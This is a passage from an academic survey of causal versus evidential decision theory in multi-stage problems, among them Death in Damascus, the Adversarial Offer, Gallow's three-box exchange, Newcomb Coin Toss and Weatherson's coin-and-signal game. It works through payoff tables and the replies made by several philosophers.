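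In Ahmed's "Dicing with Death", the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo can pay a small fee to let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how it will land. Suppose survival is worth 10 units and death 0. The causal values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. Letting the coin decide is worth 5 minus the fee, so CDT never recommends it. Ahmed thinks paying for the coin is obviously right and concludes that CDT is false.

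Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT's answer with two penalty kicks. The kicker has a device that randomises the shot's direction but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper predicts the shot by watching the kicker's movements, so using the device at the last moment spoils the prediction. In the second, the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu argues that the device now only leaves a scar, and that people want the coin in Death's case because they confuse that case with the first kick. However, the goalkeeper with closed eyes still saves 99% of penalties. An onlooker would rather bet on a kicker who uses the device, and so has a 50% chance of scoring, than on one who doesn't. Lu's second case therefore raises the original dispute again without settling it.

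Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, doubts that the coin is worth anything. A man with credence 0.5 that he will die in Aleppo is unsure whether going there is certain to kill him or certain to be safe. The coin would give him a one-half chance of dying in either case, which is better in the first and worse in the second. But 0.5 is the credence CDT uses. If the man learned that he was going to Aleppo, he would be nearly certain of dying there, so Solomon's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks he should take that into account. Even a causal agent would pay for the coin if it had to decide whether to buy it before choosing a city, for the same reason as with the vials.

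The seller can also adapt to a buyer who might choose by tossing a coin. If she fills neither box when she predicts a toss, a causal buyer may believe that both boxes are empty and keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore propose a seller who can see whether he is randomising and who empties both boxes if he does. Tossing the coin then causes a loss of about $1, so a causal buyer won't do it. He faces the original problem again and buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider detecting a toss no less realistic than predicting a choice, although this seller must be able to remove the money while the buyer is deciding.

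### If CDT never licenses the purchase

Some causal theorists deny that CDT recommends buying either box, because neither purchase is ratifiable. A buyer who is confident that he will take B1 expects to lose $0.25 on it and expects B2 to be worth at least $1.25 more than its price. Declining isn't ratifiable either. If he is confident that he will buy neither box, he thinks the seller probably foresaw this and filled both, so he expects each to be worth at least $1.25 more than its price.

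In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz says that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of CDT evaluates options using the agent's credences before deliberation. He prefers a version that requires an act to have the highest expected value at the moment of choice. On this version, the buyer should remain undecided on Tuesday. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. The buyer also does better than an evidential agent, who buys nothing and gains nothing.

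If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks declining is still intuitively better than buying, but he could also accept that no act is either permissible or forbidden. Paying the $0.20 would then make sense only for a buyer who expected, for whatever reason, to buy a box on Tuesday. With an accuracy of 0.75, his expected loss is $0.25 times his credence that he will buy, so that credence must be above 0.8. Schwarz concludes that CDT doesn't license the choices that lead to the certain loss.

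That seems a fair answer to the charge that CDT recommends losing money, but it leaves a predictable buyer without advice on Tuesday. To recommend declining, a causal theorist needs a further rule. The obvious reason to decline is that people who buy a box usually lose money, but this treats the act of buying as evidence, which CDT does not allow.

Requiring a ratifiable act whenever there is one creates problems in other cases. Spencer and Wells use an example from Skyrms with three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to choose J, J holds $1 and the others are empty. If it expected K, J is empty, K holds $9 and L holds $10. If it expected L, J is empty, K holds $10 and L holds $9. Choosing J is the only ratifiable act, so the rule requires the agent to take about $1 when it could expect about $9 from either of the other shells.

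### Risk aversion and imprecise credences

In his 2025 paper, Solomon argues that a risk-averse causal agent can take the envelope. He uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which the agent starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its credence that it will do at least that well. Suppose r(p) = p², and the agent has credence 0.5 that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and 0.25 for each box. A box is then worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50, or $31.25, less than the $40 in the envelope. The dollar amounts here stand for utilities, so this is a stronger kind of risk aversion than ordinary reluctance to gamble with money. Solomon concludes that such an agent would enter Room 2, as Spencer thinks it should.

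This works only if the agent can count on taking the envelope. With a predictor who is 90% accurate and whose errors are split evenly, Solomon finds that deliberation ends with a credence of about 0.85 in taking the envelope and 0.07 in taking each box. Before it chooses a room, the agent therefore has about a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing. By the same squared rule, entering is worth only about $30, so the agent still prefers the $35 in Room 1. If it were certain of taking the envelope, it would value each box at about $45 and want to switch.

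The same agent does little better in the Adversarial Offer. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.75 and its errors are evenly divided, the agent finishes deliberating with a credence of only about 0.05 that it will decline to buy. Solomon acknowledges that causal theorists who reject this kind of risk aversion need another answer to Two Rooms, and mentions Gerard Rothfus's plan-based version of CDT as one possibility.

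Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, with B1 probably empty on one and B2 probably empty on another. If he judges each option by its worst expected value, he declines both boxes. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, since that is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. Borchert also favors paying more attention to imprecise credences in the Frustrater, and thinks the same considerations apply to the Adversarial Offer. But this works only if the buyer still suspects each box of being empty when he expects to buy neither. If all his distributions take that expectation into account, they all give each box at least a 75% chance of holding $3, and he wants to buy again.

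Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* shows how hard it is to find a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. Gallow's theory recommends both, but its advice about the envelope depends on how much money is in the boxes. An agent that takes a box as predicted gets $40 less than it would have got from the envelope, while an agent that takes the envelope as predicted gets only $10 less than it would have got from a box, so the theory favors the envelope. If the boxes hold $200 between them, the $10 difference rises to $60 and the theory favors a box, even though the predictor is just as likely to frustrate the choice.

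Borchert and Spencer then let the agent either take the $40 envelope immediately or face this doubled problem, in which the envelope is still available. On Gallow's theory, facing the problem is bad news compared with taking the envelope if the agent has any credence that it would take a box.

Spencer's own theory, which also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater, has trouble with another variation. The boxes again hold $200, and the agent can take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected the agent to pay. Two-boxers should think paying wastes $20, since it can't affect what is already in the envelope. Borchert and Spencer think that anyone who accepts both original verdicts should take the envelope without paying. CDT instead recommends taking one of the boxes, while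 EDT and Spencer's theory both recommend paying.

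## When the later offer is to undo or exchange the first choice

The Monday offer to cancel the sale comes before the buyer has chosen a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer first considered making the extra offer after the buyer had paid $1 for a box. The seller would let him reverse the purchase for a small fee, so he would have no box and lose only the fee. They dropped the idea because a causal buyer who knows he can reverse the purchase may not buy in the first place.

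### A refund for a small fee

Suppose the fee is $0.10. Once the buyer has bought a box, he expects to lose $0.25 by keeping it and is certain to lose $0.10 by returning it, so he returns it. He would do the same at any fee below $0.25.

A buyer who reasons backward foresees this. Buying either box now costs him $0.10 whatever the seller predicted, and declining costs nothing, so CDT recommends declining. Even a buyer who is sure that both boxes are full should decline, because he expects to hand back whichever one he buys. Declining was not ratifiable in the original problem, and the refund makes it so. (As in Psycho Insurance, this assumes that buying a box would convince him that the seller had foreseen it. If he would still think the box was full, he would keep it.)

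If the refund comes as a surprise, the buyer has already bought a box, and he pays $0.10 to return it. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't count this certain loss against CDT, since they require the buyer to know all the rules from the start. The refund also doesn't harm him, because his expected loss without it would have been $0.25. It does harm the seller, who collects $0.10 instead of an expected $0.25. If she announces the refund in advance, she sells nothing.

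The prospect of a refund deters a buyer only if he is fairly confident that the seller will offer it. Suppose he is sure that exactly one box is full and thinks each is equally likely to be the full one. Without a refund, CDT values a purchase at $0.50. If q is his credence that the seller will offer the refund, buying is worth $0.50 × (1 − q) − $0.10 × q, which is positive as long as q is below five sixths.

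The protection also depends on what the seller predicted. If she chose which boxes to fill by predicting what the buyer would finally hold, the refund only moves the instability from the purchase to the return. A buyer who expects to return his box should believe that she foresaw him ending with nothing and filled both, so he wants to keep it. But if he expects to keep it, he should believe that it is probably empty, so he wants to return it.

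### Gallow's three boxes

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes an exchange offer that a causal agent accepts even if it has known about the offer all along. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. An assistant then offers to swap it for the next box in the cycle (B for A, C for B, or A for C) at a price of $60. A predictor has already filled the boxes according to which one it expected the agent to end up with. It put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. After subtracting the price of any swap, the payoffs are:

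| | Predicted to end with A | Predicted to end with B | Predicted to end with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, keep it | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take A, swap for B | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Take B, keep it | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take B, swap for C | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |
| Take C, keep it | −$100 | $100 | $0 |
| Take C, swap for A | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |

Suppose the agent has taken A. It can no longer end up with C, so if the predictor is perfect, the prediction was either A or B. Gallow used this simplified version in a discussion with Schwarz. Let x be the agent's credence that it will keep A, and therefore also its credence that the predictor expected it to. Under CDT:

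- Keeping A is worth 100x − 100, because A holds a $100 bill if the prediction was B.
- Swapping is worth 100x − 60, because B holds $100 if the prediction was A, and the swap costs $60.

In both possible cases, B is worth $100 more than A and swapping costs $60, so the agent gains $40 by swapping, whatever x is. The same reasoning applies to an agent that starts with B or C, so a causal agent always swaps. The predictor foresees this, so the agent ends up with an empty box and has lost $60.

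An evidential agent that has taken box A expects $0 from keeping it, since the predictor would have foreseen that choice too, and expects to lose $60 by swapping. It therefore keeps the box and breaks even.

In the published version, the predictor is right 80% of the time and its errors are divided equally between the other two boxes. Keeping is then worth 70x − 70 and swapping 70x − 60. The advantage of swapping shrinks to $10 because there is now a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected the agent to end up with C, in which case the agent pays $60 to exchange $100 for a bill for $100. If the accuracy is r and errors are still divided equally, a causal agent would pay at most $150 × r − $50 to swap. It therefore pays $60 if the accuracy is above about 73%, and it would pay something to swap even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance. At 80% accuracy, the agent's final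 box is usually empty and otherwise equally likely to hold $100 or a bill for $100, so the agent still loses $60 on average.

Unlike in Ahmed's Insurance, switching to another version of CDT doesn't help here. Gallow's argument relies only on what he calls Minimal CDT, the principle that if one of two options has the higher causal expected value whichever of them the agent expects to choose, the agent must choose it. The theories of Joyce, Wedgwood, Barnett, Podgorski and Spencer all satisfy this principle, as does Gallow's own, although he rejects orthodox CDT.

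Foresight does not help either, because the agent must take a box and will pay to exchange whichever one it takes. The buyer with a refund, by contrast, could avoid the fee by not buying. If the host let a causal agent leave with nothing before the first choice, the agent would go, since it expects to lose $60 by staying.

### Paying for a different order

Gallow also describes a version without swaps, in which the agent can pay $60 to have the same boxes offered in another order. If it doesn't pay, it can take A or go on to choose between B and C. If it pays, it can take B or go on to choose between A and C. The predictor is again 80% accurate about the final box.

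By the same calculation as before, a causal agent that has only two boxes to choose from prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. In the free order, it knows that declining A would lead to C, so it takes A. In the other order, it knows that declining B would lead to A, so it takes B. At the start, it is therefore choosing between A for nothing and B for $60, and it pays the $60. But it could have had B for nothing in the free order by declining A and then taking B.

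These preferences seem to conflict with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an irrelevant option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. If the agent may take A when all three boxes are on offer, removing C makes taking A impermissible. The same problem arises for B and C. Gallow replies that C is relevant to the choice between A and B because it creates a cycle of preferences, in which B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. He would apply the principle only when the added option creates no such cycle.

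This is a reasonable way to save the principle, since removing C changes what the agent should believe about the prediction. But the agent still loses money, and Gallow concedes that no redefinition of an irrelevant option will prevent that. He defends the loss separately.

### Choosing the first box

Schwarz argues that an agent that knows it will swap has no stable first choice among the three boxes, which look alike at the start, and no stable state of indecision either. If the agent expects to take A and swap for B, the prediction was probably B, and it would do better to take B and swap for C, gaining $40 instead of losing $60. The same problem arises once it expects to take B.

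Schwarz is right that no single box is a stable choice, but his argument against indecision depends on a mistake. His table for the first stage uses the contents of the box the agent hands over instead of the box it receives, which puts the value of being undecided at −$160. The correct value is −$60. An undecided agent that gives each prediction a credence of one third also values each first choice at −$60 (the average of $40, −$60 and −$160), so it has no reason to stop being undecided and can take any of the three boxes.

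The predictor must still be able to foresee which box an undecided agent will take. Gallow stipulates that it can, however the agent's deliberation goes. If it couldn't, an agent that had taken A would still regard all three predictions as equally likely. The agent would value keeping A at $0 and swapping at −$60, and so would refuse the swap.

A causal agent would therefore pay for an unpredictable coin, or for a die if there are three boxes. Suppose the predictor picks a box at random when it foresees the agent rolling a die. An agent that rolls expects to keep its box and break even, while one that picks a box directly expects to swap and lose $60. CDT then recommends rolling, although in the Adversarial Offer it never strictly preferred to toss a coin.

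### Selves with one goal

Gallow calls the loss an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons." In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each of them gains by adding another animal. Gallow compares an agent's temporal parts to separate people who face separate decisions and can't coordinate. An agent that can't bind its later self may be led to predictable ruin by choices that are each rational, and he thinks this is no evidence that any of them was irrational. (This is the kind of defence that Meacham rejects.)

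Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons can't arise among people who care only about the total good of the community. A herder who wanted the whole village's herds to thrive would not overgraze the pasture. The agent's selves are like that herder, because each wants only to maximise the agent's total winnings. No self gains from the swap at another's expense, and the assistant gets the $60.

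That rules out a conflict of interests, but the selves can still disagree because their credences differ, as in Ahmed's Insurance. Before the first choice, an agent with a credence of one third in each prediction values taking A and keeping it at $0, and taking A and swapping it at −$60. Once it has taken A and expects to swap, it values keeping A at −$100 and swapping at −$60. The later self therefore prefers to swap, though the earlier self would want it to keep A.

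But the disagreement disappears if, as Schwarz supposes, the agent decides in advance whether it will swap, without yet deciding which box to take. If the predictor is perfect, it has foreseen the agent's first box. If it also foresaw a swap, the first box holds $100 and the next holds nothing. If it foresaw no swap, the first box holds nothing and the next holds $100. Swapping is better by $40 in either case, so the earlier self recommends it too.

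The earlier self's answers differ because it holds different things fixed for each question. When it considers taking A in particular, it includes cases in which the predictor expected it to start with B or C. When it considers swapping in general, it assumes it will start with whichever box the predictor expected.

This limits Gallow's claim that agents who can bind themselves would avoid the loss. If an agent could commit only to swapping or not swapping, and only after the prediction, it would commit to swapping and still lose the $60. To avoid the loss, it would have to commit before the prediction or choose the box and its answer to the assistant together. If it chose them together, taking B and keeping it would be plainly better than taking A and swapping for B. Gallow's explanation therefore works for some kinds of binding, but a lack of coordination between selves can't fully explain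 the loss when both selves favour the swap.

### Who gets the worse boxes?

Schwarz's own explanation is closer to the usual defence of two-boxing, that the predictor gives CDT agents worse options. He imagines watching many agents play, with the contents of the boxes in view. Take one evidential agent and one causal agent, both of whom a perfect predictor expects to start with A. It expects the evidential agent to keep A and the causal agent to swap it for B, and fills the boxes accordingly:

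| | Evidential agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of A | $0 | −$100 |
| Contents of B | $100 | $0 |
| Result of keeping A | $0 | −$100 |
| Result of paying $60 for B | $40 | −$60 |

At the second stage, each of the causal agent's options is $100 worse than the evidential agent's corresponding option. The causal agent chooses the better of its two options, while the evidential agent gets $40 less than it could have by choosing the other one. Someone who could see into the boxes would want both of them to swap. Schwarz also denies that the causal agent brought its bad options on itself, because nothing it did at the first stage changed what was in the boxes.

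The comparison looks different if we match the agents by the box they end up with, which is what the predictor used to fill the boxes. If an evidential agent takes B and keeps it, and a causal agent takes A and swaps it for B, they face identical boxes, with a bill in A, nothing in B, and $100 in C. Both leave with B, but the causal agent has paid $60 more. Gallow has this comparison in mind when he says that the same money was in the same place for both agents.

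Gallow has the stronger argument about the first stage. The million that a two-boxer misses isn't there to be taken, but one of the three boxes always contains $100, and the causal agent is free to take that box and keep it. Every column of the payoff table contains the same six amounts in a different order, so the prediction never gives one agent a better range of outcomes than another. Schwarz himself accepts that, strictly speaking, causal agents don't have worse options at the first stage.

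His comparison explains why a causal theorist should approve of the swap once the agent holds A, but it can't excuse the whole series in the way that an empty box excuses a two-boxer. For that, the causal theorist needs the argument about control from Newcomb Insurance, that an agent choosing its first box doesn't also choose what it will say to the assistant. The argument is harder to accept here. In Newcomb Insurance, the better series led to a different bet. Here it leads to the same box, and all the agent gets for the extra $60 is having taken another box first.

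## When evidential decision theory pays for a later choice

Causal agents have suffered most of the losses so far, but an evidential agent can also lose money over several stages, because what it learns between them can change what it wants to do. An evidential agent that foresees this may pay to stay ignorant or to give up control of the later choice.

### Paying not to look

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes once the agent has seen what they contain, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of looking into the opaque box.

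Before looking, the evidential agent prefers to take one box. At an accuracy of 0.99, it would pay up to $979,000, the difference between the expected values of the two acts, for a device that forced it to take one box. Without the device, it looks, takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. A causal agent would pay for the device only if the predictor might not have made its prediction yet.

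Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, makes looking itself a choice. In his Viewcomb problem, the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. The evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, so deciding to look is already evidence that the predictor expected two-boxing. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, looking is worth $101,000 and not looking is worth $900,000. The agent will pay up to $799,000 to keep the box shut. (Everitt and colleagues' next-act version of EDT would pay less, because in their model the decision to look is no evidence about the prediction.)

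This conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence costs next to nothing. But Wells doesn't think that Viewcomb refutes EDT, because evidential agents who pay a small fee end up far richer than causal agents, who look and take both boxes. Only people who look and then leave the $1,000 behind do better. Wells calls them insane, though policy theorists endorse their choice.

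In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a similar problem in which the agent pays $1 not to learn what is in the box. They also treat the payment as a mild embarrassment at most. The dollar buys the agent something, since paying prevents a later choice that the agent now considers worse.

### Yankees and Red Sox

Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which evidential agents seem to end up poorer than causal ones. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, a bettor must back one team, and just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

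| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

If the predictor tells her that she will win, she gains $2 by betting on the Red Sox and only $1 by betting on the Yankees. If he tells her that she will lose, she loses $1 by betting on the Red Sox and $2 by betting on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, and following this advice loses an average of $0.70 per game. Always betting on the Yankees would gain an average of $0.70. According to Arntzenius, CDT recommends the Yankees every time, because the announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win.

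In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) argue that the example is subtly incoherent, and they rely on Michael Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation can be coherent. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts.

The objection about averages is that the loss of $0.70 is an average over all games, but when the bettor chooses, she already knows whether she will win. Among people who know they will win, those who back the Red Sox always do better, and the same is true among people who know they will lose. Ahmed's 2014 book compares her to someone who has felt dizzy all weekend and is deciding whether to pay for a check-up. People who stay at home do better on average because they are mostly well, while people who go for check-ups are mostly ill. That is no reason for someone who already has symptoms to stay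 at home.

Wells objects instead that a causal agent can't be confident that she will bet on the Yankees. Once the predictor has told her that she will lose, the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. CDT favors betting on the Yankees only if her credence that they will win is above two thirds. But whichever team she expects to bet on, she is confident that it will lose, so she always has a reason to switch, like the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo.

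The bets can still be used as a money pump against EDT, meaning a series of trades that returns an agent to its starting position with less money. In a constructed example, the bettor starts with a ticket on the Red Sox. Before the announcement, she values a Yankees ticket at $1.40 more than her own and pays $1 to swap. After the announcement, she values a Red Sox ticket at $1 more than a Yankees ticket, whatever she has heard, and pays $0.50 to swap back. She ends up with a Red Sox ticket again, but $1.50 poorer.

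But the money pump works only on a bettor who doesn't foresee the second trade. If she reasons backward, she refuses the first swap, since she would only undo it. She would, however, pay up to $1.40 per game for the predictor to make no announcement. Wells considers a version in which she can arrange this for a small fee before the series begins. The evidential agent pays the fee and then backs the Yankees every time. The causal agent does the same, because she can't trust herself to back the Yankees after an announcement, and the two end up equally rich.

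### Did the two-boxer have a chance?

Two-boxers' standard reply to the argument that one-boxers end up richer is that one-boxers had better opportunities. Wells illustrates this with Bluecomb, in which an observer has put the million in the opaque box if he judged that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets a million, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but leaves $1,000 behind each time for no reason. Under EDT, too, Blue and Green should each take both boxes, since they know their own eye color.

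Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the kind of brain the predictor rewards. On this view, wealth is a sign of good decisions only when the people being compared had the same chances.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence and attacks it with a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. Jones is about to vote in the 2008 US presidential election. Black, a neurosurgeon, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern of activity that must occur shortly before any decision to vote for McCain, but can also occur without such a decision. If the pattern appears, Black makes Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Philosophers who use such examples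 usually say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

Ahmed then changes the story step by step until it becomes a Newcomb problem. Black can no longer interfere with Jones's choice, only with a machine that pays out money. The "O" button pays $1,000 and the "M" button pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1 million to the payout of both buttons. Pressing "M" therefore corresponds to taking one box. Jones knows all this, presses "O", and gets $1,000.

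The reasoning about the vote implies that Black has left Jones no opportunity to press "M" without receiving the million. But Black did nothing to stop him from pressing "M". Ahmed infers that Jones did have an opportunity to make a million, so he can't excuse his poverty by saying that he lacked one. Anyone who wants to keep the opportunity defence has to explain which step fails. The step most likely to fail is the claim that Jones couldn't have voted for McCain.

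A causal theorist can accept that consequence. She will hold fixed the fact that the pattern didn't appear, and conclude that pressing "M" would have brought Jones nothing. But by Ahmed's stipulation nobody ever presses "M" without first showing the pattern, so the opportunity she describes is one that the laws governing Jones's brain rule out. The argument depends on the claim that opportunities have to respect those laws, and two-boxers have no independent reason to accept it.

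### A coin, a light and a fee

Wells accepts the opportunity defence and looks for a problem in which the opportunities are equal but the two theories still imply different choices. He calls it Newcomb Coin Toss.

A box holds either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and a fair coin has determined which. The agent must take the box but can choose how. It can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor predicted whether the agent would pay, and then set a light:

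| | Predictor expected the agent to take the box for free | Predictor expected the agent to pay for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | Light on | On or off, by a fair coin |
| Box holds the invoice | On or off, by a fair coin | Light off |

Before deciding about the box, the agent can look at the light for free. To choose without looking, it must pay $2,000.

Buying the box is no evidence about its contents for an agent that hasn't seen the light, since the coin settled them before the predictor arrived. But the light depends on both the contents and the prediction. Once the agent knows whether it is on, information about the prediction becomes information about the contents. With a perfect predictor, the evidential values are:

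- If the light is on, buying shows that the predictor expected a purchase, and then only a check could have led to the light being on. The agent gains $3,000 for certain. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667.
- If the light is off, taking the box for free shows that it must hold the invoice, so the agent loses $4,000. Buying leaves a one-third chance of the check and is worth about −$3,667.

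In both cases, buying raises the agent's credence in the check by 1/3. The check is worth $10,000 more than the invoice, so this good news is worth $3,333, slightly more than the $3,000 price. EDT therefore recommends buying the box whatever the light shows. Wells finds that EDT still recommends buying, by a margin of about $200, when the predictor is right 99% of the time. With these prices, the advantage disappears if accuracy falls below about 97%.

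The evidential agent can foresee that it will buy the box if it looks at the light. Before it looks, that purchase has an expected value of −$2,000. If it pays the $2,000 fee instead, it will take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average, including the fee. So it pays, and would pay up to $3,000, to prevent its own later choice to buy the box.

The causal agent looks and takes the box for free, because buying costs $3,000 more whatever the box holds. The agent gains an average of $1,000. Both agents take the same box in the same way and differ only in the fee.

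Wells claims that this comparison is fair in a way that Newcomb's problem is not. The predictor never touches the box, and the coin gives evidential and causal agents the same chance of finding the check. He concludes that the evidential agent is poorer because EDT gives bad advice.

An evidentialist could reply that the agent loses money only because it can't bind itself. If it could bind itself at the start to look and then take the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so. Wells answers that causal agents can't bind themselves in this problem either, yet they do better, so this inability can't explain the difference. He would excuse a bad result only if no theory's followers could avoid it without binding themselves.

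This standard is reasonable but awkward for causal theorists. In Gallow's problem with three boxes, an evidential agent that can't bind itself breaks even, while a causal agent pays $60 to swap. If Wells is right that EDT's result in his problem can't be excused, then causal theorists can't excuse CDT's result in Gallow's problem by pointing to the agent's inability to bind itself.

### Ahmed's reply to Wells

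In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has presented any decision problem in which evidential agents have the same opportunities as causal agents but end up poorer. He distinguishes four problems that Wells might be describing and concludes that in all of them evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents, although they typically also have better opportunities for money. He adds a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but do worse.

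His complaint about the first stage, as Weatherson reports it, is that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations. The evidential agent expects to use EDT at the second stage and the causal agent expects to use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this criticism of Wells.

Evidential and causal agents act differently at the first stage because they expect to act differently at the second, not because EDT and CDT disagree about the fee itself. Weatherson notes that a causal agent that expected to become an evidential one before the second stage would also pay the fee. An evidential agent that was somehow sure of taking the box for free after looking would keep its $2,000.

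The second stage has a complication of its own. If agents of both kinds looked at the light and then followed their theories, these would be their average results with a perfect predictor:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then buy (EDT) | $3,000, a quarter of the time | −$3,667, three quarters of the time | −$2,000 |
| Look, then take it for free (CDT) | $2,667, three quarters of the time | −$4,000, a quarter of the time | $1,000 |

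The buyers do $333 better whether the light is on or off, but they do $3,000 worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every subgroup is reversed in the whole population. It happens here because buyers see the light on much less often than non-buyers do. An evidentialist can therefore repeat the answer to Arntzenius, that we should compare people who have the same information when they choose.

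That answer is less convincing here than it was for the Yankees. The light only sorts the boxes into two groups, and sorts them differently for people the predictor expects to buy. It has no effect on anyone's money. Half of the buyers had a check, the same proportion as among the others, and all of them paid $3,000 they could have kept.

Weatherson thinks Wells's argument survives Ahmed's criticism. In the original Newcomb problem, the two agents also have different credences, since the causal agent believes the opaque box is empty and the evidential agent believes it is full. If different credences make a comparison unfair, the argument that one-boxers are richer also relies on an unfair comparison.

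In the original problem, the agents agree about what each act indicates and differ only over which act they will perform, but in Wells's problem they disagree about the value of looking, even though each is right about itself. They disagree only because one of them will follow EDT's advice at the second stage, which is the advice Wells set out to test. An evidentialist who counts following that advice as part of the agent's circumstances has protected EDT from any objection that involves foreseeing its later recommendations.

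### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think there is a clearer case against EDT, in which the agent pays and gets nothing in return. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. They show him a colored light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green. If it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever the light is red, John may pay $1 to ensure that it will be red in any later round. After each decision, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

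If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means that he faces torture with probability 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence for tails. How much weaker depends on how one should update when one doesn't know what time it is, which is disputed. To avoid this dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein also consider lights that are bright in one round and dim in the other, in an order that John doesn't know. His credence that he faces torture is then 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar, EDT recommends paying.

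The coin has already landed, so payers face torture exactly as often as everyone else, and they are a dollar or two poorer. CDT recommends keeping the money. So does functional decision theory, a policy theory that evaluates the agent's decision procedure.

Torture follows a red light less often for payers than for others, as an evidentialist could point out, but only because payers arrange to see more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine patient who learns that he once paid to receive false warnings of attacks. He can be glad to learn this, because it makes today's warning less alarming, but it would be foolish to pay now just to have that thought.

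They acknowledge that a version of EDT with a ratifiability requirement might avoid this result. The example is more damaging to ordinary EDT than Viewcomb or Newcomb Coin Toss is. John faces no later decision about the boxes, the light or his captors that he could be protecting himself from. The example also requires no exotic predictor, only someone who knows that he would do the same thing twice.

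### The coin-and-signal game

Weatherson also wanted a case in which nobody could blame the result on what the agents expect to do later. His game has a human Chooser and a Demon, who is an excellent predictor. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed, but Demon doesn't. Chooser then announces "Up" or "Down", and Demon guesses how the coin landed, trying to be right. These are Chooser's payoffs in units of value:

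| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game starts, Demon predicts Chooser's strategy, meaning what Chooser would announce after heads and after tails. Demon uses that prediction to interpret the announcement. If the announcement contains no information about the coin, or contradicts the prediction, Demon tosses a coin of his own and guesses accordingly.

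After heads, every theory recommends Up, since Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. Demon knows this. The theories can disagree only about what to do after tails, where there are four possibilities:

- If Demon expected Up after tails, hearing Up gives him no information. He guesses at random, and Chooser gets the average of 40 and 28, which is 34.
- If Demon expected Up and hears Down, the announcement surprises him and he again guesses at random. Chooser gets the average of 0 and 44, which is 22.
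- If Demon expected Down and hears Up, he wrongly concludes that the coin landed heads, and Chooser gets 40.
- If Demon expected Down and hears Down, he correctly guesses tails, and Chooser gets 44.

These are the payoffs that Weatherson used to sort the causal theories into groups. As before, EDT recommends Down and Gallow's theory recommends Up.

An evidential Chooser announces Down after tails and gets 44. Demon can therefore infer from Up that the coin landed heads, and Chooser then gets only 40. The average over both results of the coin is 42. A follower of Gallow's theory announces Up every time, so Demon learns nothing from the announcement. This Chooser gets 34 after tails and, after heads, either 40 or 400 with equal probability, for an average of 220. The overall average is 127. Compared with this Chooser, the evidential Chooser gets 10 more after tails but, on average, 180 less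 after heads.

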